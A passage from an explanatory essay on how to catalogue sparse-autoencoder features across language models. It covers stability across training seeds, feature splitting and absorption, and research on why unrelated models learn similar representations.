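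One gene can also have several functions. The Alliance of Genome Resources' *GRS1* page lists the enzyme's work with glycine, binding to messenger RNA, and helping to end the copying of DNA into RNA. A feature may likewise need more than one role link.

The GO also uses descent to fill gaps in its records of function. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how curators mark where functions appeared or disappeared on a gene family's tree, then infer the functions of untested genes. This gave annotations to 82% of human protein-coding genes, compared with 68% from experiments alone. The inferred annotations have their own code, IBA, so researchers can avoid circularity by excluding them when testing whether descent predicts function.

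### What a feature record could contain

The example record below applies these ideas to a feature for French text. All its models and values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | F000217 |
| Label | French text |
| Reference latent | Model A, layer 12, dictionary 1, latent 6021 |
| Extraction method | Sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents, 50 active per token; 500 million tokens of web text |
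| Similarity | Model B, layer 20, latent 911; correlation 0.81 over a million tokens; mutual best match |
| Descent | Model A-Chat; inherited weights, according to the developer; cosine 0.94 with the original direction |
| Role | Promotes French output; removal cut French answers in Model A from 92% to 15% on 200 prompts; untested in Model B |
| Absences | Model C; no correlation above 0.2 in one dictionary, on text with 40,000 French tokens |
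| History | Version 2 removed a similarity link to Model D after a test on broader text |

The record includes the extraction method because retraining a dictionary can change its concepts, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. A similarity link could also require stricter evidence than one correlation. For dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared only if one-to-one matchings of the encoder directions and of the decoder directions pair it with the same counterpart, and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. That test wouldn't work between separately trained models without first aligning their coordinates.

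It is harder to record that a model lacks a feature than that a species lacks a gene. Biologists can establish that a gene is missing because they have the species' complete genome, but no dictionary is a complete list of a model's features. Model C might represent French in another layer, or spread it over several latents. The entry has to state where and how researchers looked, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a failed search for proof that the feature is missing.

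Public catalogues store only some of the information needed to group features across models. Neuronpedia's entries identify and label each latent and give some indication of its role, but they don't list its counterparts in other models, its descendants or the models that lack the feature. The labels can also be misleading without further evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia labels "mathematical or programming notation" but that fires on 99% of the tokens in the Pile.

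### Whether such a catalogue would predict anything

A catalogue with several groupings might never be proved wrong, because one of them could fit whatever researchers find. Suppose a latent in a new chat model descends from a base model's threat detector, which has no effect on refusals. Suppose the new latent also fires on the same text as a latent that triggers refusals in another chat model. The descent link predicts that the new latent won't trigger refusals, but the similarity link predicts that it will. If the catalogue's makers counted a correct prediction from either link as a success, they would succeed whatever the latent did. Even if each prediction were set by a separate coin flip, at least one would be right 75% of the time.

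The catalogue's makers can avoid this by deciding in advance which link to use for each type of prediction, or how to weight the links. Biologists did this for microbial growth rates, combining a prediction from the evolutionary tree with one from the genome based on the microbe's distance from known relatives. But keeping several groupings doesn't determine the weights, so researchers have to estimate them from models whose features they already know. Until they do, the objection is largely right.

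The labour of curation is a more practical problem. Aleksander and colleagues report that GO curators took new experimental annotations from about 15,000 papers in three years. Even so, manual annotations are a small share of the total. *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation* gives an earlier count of 1.1 million out of 126 million, with the rest generated by computers. A feature catalogue would probably also have a small tested core and a much larger set of inferred links.

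Similarity links should take fairly little computing to make. Comparing every pair among 40 models takes 780 comparisons, but a new model only has to be compared with the existing groups. *OrthoDB v11*, which describes another database of orthologs, recommends this for new genomes because it takes far less computing than rebuilding the groups. Descent links take even less work, since one record of a model's parent can supply provisional links for all its features.

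Grouping latents by role takes the most time because each one has to be tested. At one second per latent, testing the 37 million in Qwen-Scope would take about 428 days on one machine, and a useful test would need many prompts and take much longer. Researchers could start with the latents that matter for safety and those most likely to reappear if someone retrained the dictionary. Lim, Dasari and Flint (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that six easily computed statistics from one training run are good predictors of which latents will reappear in one common type of autoencoder.

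### Names that survive reclassification

Even if a catalogue has several groupings, people need one name for each feature. Zoology suggests that no single grouping has to decide where each name applies. Zoologists often disagree about the boundaries of a species, so they attach each name to a type, usually a single preserved specimen. Under ICZN's *Article 61. Principle of Typification*, part of the international code for naming animals, the type determines which name is valid no matter where a zoologist draws the boundaries. If someone splits a species in two, the part that includes the type specimen keeps the name.

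A catalogue could tie each identifier to a reference latent. Suppose it has one entry for base64, and a larger dictionary then divides that feature into three. The new group containing the reference latent would keep the old identifier, and the other two would get new ones. Researchers who preferred a single broad group could still use the old identifier for all three. The reference latent doesn't have to be typical of its group, since it is only used to decide which group keeps the identifier.

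Zoological names aren't fully independent of classification, though. A species' name includes its genus, so it changes when a zoologist moves the species to another genus. The GO avoids this by giving each term a plain number. It also keeps dated releases, marks obsolete terms and lists replacements where they exist. These records matter because its curators removed 4,173 terms in three years and added 768. If a feature catalogue used the same system, someone reading an old audit could find out what its feature numbers meant at the time.

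A type is useful only if people can go back and examine it. Museums preserve specimens partly for this reason, and a catalogue would have to preserve the reference model's weights as well as the dictionary. Latents from closed models would therefore make poor types, even when auditors most want to understand those models.

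## Whether features are stable enough to be classified

So far, the units being grouped have mostly been single latents. But if a researcher trains a second dictionary on the same model, many of its latents differ from those in the first. The model hasn't changed, so the difference must come from the dictionaries.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had about 131,000 latents and was trained on the same text and the same layer of Llama 3 8B. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity between their decoder directions, then made a separate pairing using the encoder vectors, which determine how strongly each latent responds to the model's activations. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7,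 and only 30% of latents met this standard.

A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is stricter than it sounds, because random directions in so many dimensions almost never come that close.

On Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents each, trained from different seeds, shared 42% of their latents. Across nine dictionaries, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being missing from any other dictionary, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others. So some latents turn up in nearly every run and others in almost none, a difference that the average overlap doesn't show.

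Some of the latents that appeared in only one dictionary had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary fired on fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A catalogue based on that dictionary might have no entry for the court citations.

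A latent can have a sensible label without being a real unit. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the latents reappeared across seeds, but their labels could still score well.

The same researchers compared types of autoencoder on the normal GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a decoder direction within the 0.7 threshold, and unstable if at most 5% did.

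| How the autoencoder keeps codes sparse | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of activations | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Top k scores, trained for several values of k | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| Top k scores | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of dictionary has the worst reconstruction, but that doesn't fully explain its stability. With 91 active latents, its reconstruction score is 0.856, about the same as that of a top-k dictionary with 32, yet 76% of its latents are stable, compared with 62% for the top-k dictionary.

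These figures look much better than 30%, partly because the test ignores encoder vectors. Dictionary size probably matters too, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and their Llama dictionaries had eight times as many latents as these. Results from small dictionaries may therefore overstate how stable features are in the large ones a catalogue would need.

### How far more training helps

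Some of the instability comes from stopping training too early. Lim and colleagues trained top-k dictionaries on Pythia-70M from three seeds and compared them at several points during training. They excluded latents that rarely fired or that matched in only one of the other two dictionaries. With 64 active latents per token, 15% of the remaining latents were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% were stable after a billion.

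Stability varied greatly with the number of active latents. After a billion tokens, 64% of all latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. Most latents in the dictionary with 256 active hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

Lim and colleagues also found that stable latents fired on nearly the same tokens as their matches, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. This is good evidence that a stable latent is a distinct unit rather than one of several similar directions that happened to pass the test. However, the runs used the same data order, which probably makes matches more likely.

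More training doesn't remove the instability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even after training on 10 billion tokens.

Ordinary quality checks don't show whether a dictionary has trained for long enough. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents met Paulo and Belrose's criterion. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. These percentages may overstate the match between dictionaries trained from different seeds, because the dictionaries compared here may have shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent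 has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

An unstable latent may still reflect something in the model. Suppose several features lie in one plane. A dictionary can represent any point in that plane by adding positive amounts of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart. If another dictionary uses the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees, each latent's best cosine similarity with a latent in the other dictionary is 0.5. By the usual test, the dictionaries share no latents, even though they cover the same plane.

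Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability is of this kind. They made artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They then looked at the unstable latents in 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. The main directions of variation among one dictionary's unstable latents described another dictionary's unstable latents nearly as well as that dictionary's own main directions did.

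But the shared subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents take up 59% to 65% of the activation space, or about 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions. Stable latents take up about 80%. A subspace that large has room for many different features, so two dictionaries sharing it is only weak evidence about which features the model has.

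Unstable latents also seem to matter less on average. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Labels mentioned parts of words for 39% of unstable latents, compared with 11% of stable ones. An auditor still couldn't ignore all unstable latents, because a rare but dangerous feature would have little effect on an average over ordinary text.

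### When a dictionary has only one solution

Mathematicians call a dictionary identifiable if there is only one solution. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* applies a slightly looser definition to SAEs, under which independent training runs with unlimited data must give nearly the same directions and the same codes, apart from differences in order and sign.

The toy dictionary from the start, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows how this can fail. The activation (0.6, 0.8) is exactly the third direction, but it is also 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. There is only one answer if a code can use a single latent, but allowing two gives at least two answers, and the reconstruction can't show which is right.

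The general rule uses the spark, which is the size of the smallest set of directions in which one is a mixture of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that a code with at most m active latents is unique if the spark is greater than 2m. The toy dictionary has a spark of 3, so the rule guarantees uniqueness for codes with one active latent but not for codes with two. Nobody knows a fast general way to compute the spark of a large dictionary.

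Real reconstructions have errors, so it also matters whether very different codes can give almost the same activation. A condition called restricted isometry rules this out:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Decoding must roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse code z, with a small distortion δ. The difference between two sparse codes is fairly sparse, so if the codes are far apart, their reconstructions must be too. The data must also contain enough combinations of features, since no method can separate two features that always occur together.

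Standard SAEs may fail to meet these conditions for several reasons. Their activations are usually positive, so they often need two latents with opposite directions to represent a property that can vary either way, and such pairs violate the usual mathematical assumptions. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that latents which fire together have sufficiently distinct directions. The encoder is also little more than a single matrix multiplication, which may be too simple to find the best code even when the dictionary is right. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that two encoders can use the same dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents, so two latents with matching directions may not fire on the same text.

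More data alone can't make features stable. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will converge, but only if the problem has a single solution and training finds it.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few active features, which they call atoms, drawn from a large fixed set. They also assume that the atoms' directions are distinct enough and that the atoms occur in enough combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the model perfectly must sometimes use at least twice as many latents at once. They also prove that a dictionary with fewer latents than atoms will still recover the most common atoms if its sparsity is right.

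This would explain why dictionaries partly disagree. They should agree on common features and may differ on the rare ones that don't all fit.

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. When dictionaries were trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of their directions matched. With principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't look for sparse codes, at most 15% matched.

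These results are strong evidence that the directions aren't arbitrary. They don't show that atoms exist, because the theory assumes that they do and because similar training could lead dictionaries to learn the same wrong directions. Peng and colleagues haven't tested the internal layers of models that write text, which most catalogues cover.

### Splitting, absorption and curved features

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with narrower ones, as in the base64 example. Peng and colleagues followed a feature for words that begin with "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, the best latent for this feature caught 88% of the examples beginning with "ap". In a dictionary of 2,048, the best latent caught only 34%, because a separate "ap" latent covered most of them. With 131,072 latents, the share rose to 93%.

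Dorrell (2026) argues instead, in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, that splitting continues as dictionaries grow. Suppose a text activates a "pet" latent and a "dog" latent with strength 1 each, for a total of 2, and their directions are at right angles. A single latent pointing midway between them would give the same reconstruction with a strength of 1.41. A penalty on the sum of activations therefore favours the combined latent if the dictionary has room for it.

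The two accounts are compatible, because Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents rather than penalising the sum of their activations. When they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, the "a" feature no longer disappeared temporarily. So splitting may reflect the autoencoder's settings more than the model.

Feature splitting makes a catalogue's count of shared features depend on the matching method. Many-to-one matching could count five narrow "a" latents as shared, while one-to-one matching would count one.

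Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a narrower one covers. Dorrell's example is a latent for words starting with "s" that doesn't fire on "short", because "short" has its own latent. Suppose two models both represent words starting with "s", but each dictionary's latent misses a different 30% of occurrences. The latents then fire together on only 40% of occurrences, and their correlation is about 0.57. A catalogue with a threshold of 0.7 would list them as different features even though both models represent the same one.

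Other properties don't fit on a single line. A model might arrange the dates of the year in a circle, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite work arguing that such properties allow several equally valid sets of latents. If two dictionaries each cover the circle with three latents, and one set is rotated 60 degrees from the other, the nearest peaks are two months apart and the test finds no matches. With six latents each, every latent is within 30 degrees of one in the other set, so it has a match with a cosine of at least 0.87, even if their peaks are a month apart. Using six latents instead of three could therefore raise the count of shared features from none to all of them without any change in the models.

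### Choosing a unit

A single latent is the easiest unit to label, test and steer with, but a close match from a dictionary trained with another seed may not have the same effect on the model's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent, separately removed its match, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original latent. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% or 70% of pairs passed. In the setting where 12% passed, 41% of the pairs with both cosine similarities above 0.7 still failed.

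The arithmetic shows why that threshold is too low for this purpose. At the layer where the latents sit, the squared difference between what they contribute, relative to the size of the first contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations over all the tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li's limit is 0.25. If two latents fire identically but c is 0.7, the error is 0.6. This formula correctly predicted whether the output test would pass for about 99% of pairs, so researchers can screen matches without running the rest of the model.

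Using a subspace or a mixture of latents when single latents didn't match helped very little in Li's image models. In the most favourable setting, replacing a latent with a group of up to eight from the other dictionary raised the number of passing pairs from 1,790 to 1,795 out of 2,560.

Mixtures did better in Pythia-70M. Li (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that only 20% of decoder directions could be matched to a single direction from another seed. When Li tried to reconstruct how latents in one layer affect latents in the next, mixtures recovered 85% of these effects for the latents active at the time, but only 47% when Li counted just the latents active in the other dictionary. The missing latents were mostly just below the cut-off for firing. Directions therefore carry over between seeds better than firing patterns do, which limits what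 a user can predict from a subspace. A subspace may suit dates or colours, but a user can't tell from it which texts activate a feature or which direction to steer in.

A family of latents, made up of a general feature and its special cases, is probably the best unit for counting features across models. In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the "a" latent missed most of the "ap" examples, but the "ap" latent caught 89% of them, so the family was as complete as the single "a" latent in the smallest dictionary. An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents biological weapons may not care how many latents the dictionary uses for them.

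There is less direct evidence for families than for single latents, and someone has to decide how broad each family should be. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents in one dictionary, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. A family covering all food would support few useful predictions, and an engineer would still have to choose one latent to steer with.

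### The same problem with traits

Biologists face this choice when they decide whether feathers are one trait or several. Some chickens have a mutation that leaves the neck bare while most other feathers grow normally. Neck feathers can therefore vary separately, but they are still feathers, so a table that lists both "feathers" and "neck feathers" counts some of the same evidence twice. A catalogue that lists both an "a" feature and an "ap" feature has the same problem.

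Two dictionaries trained from different seeds can divide the same model's activations into different features, much as two taxonomists can divide the same bird into different traits. Unlike taxonomists, interpretability researchers can repeat the division many times and count how often each feature recurs. However, a feature that recurs every time can still be an artefact. For example, if the training objective favours absorption, every seed may produce a latent for words starting with "s" that doesn't activate on "short".

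### Which grouping rules suffer most

Unstable latents probably cause the most trouble for grouping by functional role. Testing a latent's effects takes substantial resources, and a researcher who retrains the dictionary can reuse the results only for latents that match very closely. The original results still hold for the directions tested, so a catalogue should store those directions and not just the latents' index numbers.

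Unstable features also make grouping by activation similarity less reliable when it depends on matches between separately trained dictionaries. Researchers can measure this effect by training two dictionaries on each model, as Wang and colleagues did with Pythia, or reduce it with a crosscoder.

Instability affects grouping by lineage least, provided that the new model inherited its parent's weights. Researchers can apply the parent's dictionary directly or adjust it for the new model, so each latent can be matched to the original. If they instead trained a new dictionary from scratch, and it overlapped with the old one as little as Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries overlapped with each other, 70% of its latents would look new even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

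## Why models with no common ancestor learn the same features

Pythia and Mamba started from unrelated random weights, yet many of their latents fire on the same tokens, so the models can't have inherited these features from a common ancestor. To predict whether a third model will have the same features, we need to know what caused them. If a French feature forms in any model trained on enough French text, we can predict it from a description of the training data. If it forms only in certain architectures or above a certain size, the catalogue has to record those conditions too.

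### One representation of reality

The boldest explanation comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a single statistical model of the world, even if they are trained on different data, with different objectives, or on images instead of text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are like the shadows, and a capable enough model of either should recover the same reality.

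To compare a language model with a vision model, the researchers used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions in the language model, then measured the overlap:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here n is the number of pairs, k is the number of neighbours, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the neighbours of pair i in the two models. If a picture and its caption share three of their ten neighbours, that pair scores 0.3. Unrelated models would score about k/n, or 0.01.

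Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better, but the highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that indicates strong agreement. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that those that solved more test tasks were more alike.

Huh and colleagues expect agreement between models to keep growing with scale. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because they have to satisfy more constraints. A larger model can also express more solutions and is more likely to find the best one. It could still find a needlessly complicated solution, but networks tend toward simple ones, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency gets stronger with size.

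They also prove convergence in an idealised case. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under their assumptions, the dot product of its representations of a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If two events occur together four times as often as chance predicts, the value is log 4, or 1.39, whether the learner sees photographs of the events or reads about them. The proof assumes that pictures and descriptions correspond one to one and lose no information. Real data isn't like that. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, words may not capture a solar eclipse, and it's hard to photograph a belief in free speech.

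### What happened in a larger test

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with many more possible neighbours. The score between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Models can agree on a small collection because it contains few close matches. If the collection has only one other picture of a car, that picture may be the nearest neighbour in both models. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest picture may show a car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption describes a car of the same make.

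A larger collection also makes the test stricter. Ten neighbours are 1% of 1,024 items but only one in 1.5 million of the larger collection. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours to keep them at 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore attributes at least part of the collapse to the change of scale. That seems right, but the strong form of the hypothesis still fails. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Vision and language models apparently agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

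It is less clear whether agreement still grows with capability. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, and the newer ones didn't follow the old trend on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Extrapolating that trend predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 worse than guessing their average agreement. But *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that poor captions hide the trend. Among 21 newer and older models, the correlation between benchmark performance and agreement was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people wrote for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length, so how clean the captions are seems to matter more than how long they are.

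Researchers also dispute what the models have in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects the scores for chance and concludes that vision and language models agree on which items are close together but not on how close they are. Shi and colleagues reply that this correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best score among many pairs of layers.

Most feature catalogues cover only language models, so the higher scores between models of the same kind are more relevant to them. But some of those scores may overstate how similar the features of unrelated models are, because they include a comparison of two OpenLlama models that differ mainly in size.

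### Overlapping constraints

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, explain this agreement without assuming that all models converge on the same features. An animal's Umwelt, a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. A bee, for example, can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red. Bosch and colleagues argue that an AI model also has an Umwelt, which depends on its training data, objective and architecture. Models should develop similar features where these constraints overlap. The vision models in these comparisons mostly learned from photographs that people took, and often from categories that people named. They may resemble each other, and human brains, only because their training was so similar.

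The hypotheses make different predictions about features that only some models have. On the Platonic view, as Bosch and colleagues interpret it, these differences are errors that each weak model makes in its own way, so they should look random and become rarer as models improve. On the Umwelt view, many of them are useful adaptations, so they should recur in other models with similar training and persist as models grow. This matters for a catalogue because adaptations may be predictable, while random errors are not.

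The party-alignment feature in Qwen fits the Umwelt view better, since it probably reflects how Qwen's developers trained the model rather than a failure to learn. Usama and Chang also compare language models with mammals, many of which have the same edge detectors in early visual cortex but differ in the later systems that plan and control movement. They suggest that language models also process their input in similar ways but reason differently.

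However, most of Bosch and colleagues' evidence for systematic differences comes from animals and people. For example, mantis shrimp have sixteen types of photoreceptor and humans have three. Their hypothesis is also hard to refute, because any two models with different features will also differ in some constraint. To test it, researchers have to predict which change in training should affect which feature. Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems may not converge, so their view isn't the extreme opposite.

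### Changing one cause at a time

The most informative experiments change one part of training and keep the rest fixed. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, did this for the numbers 0 to 999. They trained language models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web pages and examined how the models represented each number. They looked for waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They also tested whether a simple classifier could find a number's remainder after division by each of these, which for 10 is its last digit. They scored the classifier with Cohen's κ:

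κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

where T is the divisor. Guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, so a classifier that gets 55% of last digits right scores 0.5.

The classifier can fail even when the wave is present. Suppose a model represents each number with a single value. If every even number has the value 0 and every odd number has the value 1, a cut-off at 0.5 separates them. If each number n has the value n instead, odd numbers are still higher by 1 on average and the wave with a period of two is just as strong, but no cut-off separates odd from even.

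The waves appeared in every model that had learned from ordinary text, from early word embeddings to DeepSeek-V3. They even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The classifier's success depended on much more:

| Change to the training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None (Transformer, Muon optimiser) | 0.85 |
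| Numbers swapped between texts | 0.29 |
| At most one number per text | 0.45 |
| At most eight numbers per text | 0.77 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | About 0 |
| AdamW optimiser | 0.72 |
| Mamba-2 architecture | 0.77 |
| LSTM architecture, AdamW optimiser | About 0 |

Changing the training data had a large effect, even though every altered version kept the overall frequency of each number. Switching between the Transformer and Mamba-2 made little difference, as Wang and colleagues found for Pythia and Mamba, but using an LSTM, an older design for processing text in sequence, removed the feature. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass layers, restored it. Nearly all current language models have these connections, so this exception would rarely affect a catalogue today.

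Fu and colleagues also changed the objective by training models only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer split each number into groups of three digits, so the model had to add modulo 1,000 to produce each part of the answer. Models trained with either optimiser represented remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With three-digit numbers, each a single token, the model did not have to work with remainders, and the representations varied with the optimiser and the random seed. Under AdamW, a model with one seed learned to add pairs of numbers it had not seen in training, but a model with another seed never did.

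The seed therefore mattered most where the task allowed several solutions. This supports Huh and colleagues' argument that more constraints leave fewer possible representations, but the constraints here came from the numeral system and the tokenizer. Models that added in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead.

Vision models also provide some evidence about the effect of training objectives. In Huh and colleagues' tests, CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, had representations more similar to those of language models than other vision models did. The similarity fell after CLIP was fine-tuned to classify photographs, but this changed its training data as well as its objective.

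### Predicting a feature's shape from the text

Researchers can sometimes work out how a model will arrange a set of features from its training text alone. Language models tend to represent the months of the year in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to how often words occur near each other. For two months i and j, this frequency is roughly

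P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(d)

where d is the time between the months and C is some function of it. March and May are about as strongly associated as August and October, because both pairs are two months apart.

The researchers prove that this symmetry leads word-embedding models, which learn only from which words occur together, to arrange the words in a circle. Suppose each season has an association score of 1 with itself, 0.3 with the seasons next to it and 0.1 with the opposite one. Along the two main directions of variation in these scores, winter is at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67), so the seasons are evenly spaced around a circle. Similar mathematics predicts a rippled curve for historical years. The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings and the internal representations of large language models.

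The circle of months survived when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words vary with the time of year, so a model can still learn the order of the months from words such as "snow" or "harvest". Because so many words carry this pattern, small differences between two collections of text probably won't destroy it. A catalogue could therefore list the circle as a feature to expect in almost any model trained on general English text.

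This kind of prediction may not extend to more abstract features. Averages over the training text drive learning mainly in its early stages, according to work reviewed in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). A feature for deception, for example, depends on context in ways that counts of word pairs would mostly miss.

### Separating the task, the language and the model

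Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared the code models Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B on Python and Rust. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used the construct and 50 that used only its keyword, for example in a comment. He then found the neurons that responded to the construct in every prompt and measured what share of them didn't respond to the keyword alone.

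Largely the same constructs had the highest shares in Qwen and DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. In both models, shares were two to three times as high for Rust constructs as for Python ones. But the most construct-specific layers were about two-thirds of the way through Qwen (layers 17 to 19 of 28) and a fifth of the way through DeepSeek (layer 6 or 7 of 32). Matching features had similar relative depths in Pythia and Mamba, so users of a catalogue based on that pattern would have looked in the wrong layers of Qwen or DeepSeek.

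Wilam concludes that the task determines which constructs get their own neurons, and the model determines where those neurons are. The experiment can't fully support this, because "the model" combines data, architecture and random seed. The models were probably also trained on a lot of the same public code, which could explain their agreement as well as the task does. The method counts only strongly active neurons. When Wilam switched off the neurons specific to seven Python constructs in Qwen, the results clearly confirmed the neurons' role for four of the constructs.

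### Which features a larger model adds

New models are often larger than the ones already in a catalogue. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models acquire separate skills in order of how often each one helps prediction. They assume that skill number k helps on a fraction of the text proportional to

1 / k^(α+1)

A larger model then has the skills of a smaller one, plus the next ones on the same list. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters can have ten times the skills. The rate at which Pythia's errors fall with size implies that α is about 0.083. With that value, the larger model's last skill on the list is useful about a twelfth as often as the smaller model's last skill.

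Data can also limit the list, because a model learns a skill only if the skill appears often enough in its training text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that repeating the same text doesn't create new rare skills. A large model trained on little text might therefore have few features that a smaller model lacks.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed the formula. Networks with more neurons or more training data solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The order was noisier when they varied network size, possibly because the random starting weights affected which subtasks a network learned. In the Pythia language models, errors on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but errors on most tokens fell at several sizes, which suggests that most predictions depend on many skills.

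Different language models seem to acquire skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 91 simple tasks to checkpoints of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when it first reached a fixed accuracy. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, even though one model was trained largely on code and another mainly on ordinary text. The models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late. Tasks that a model never learned tied for last place, which may have raised the correlations somewhat.

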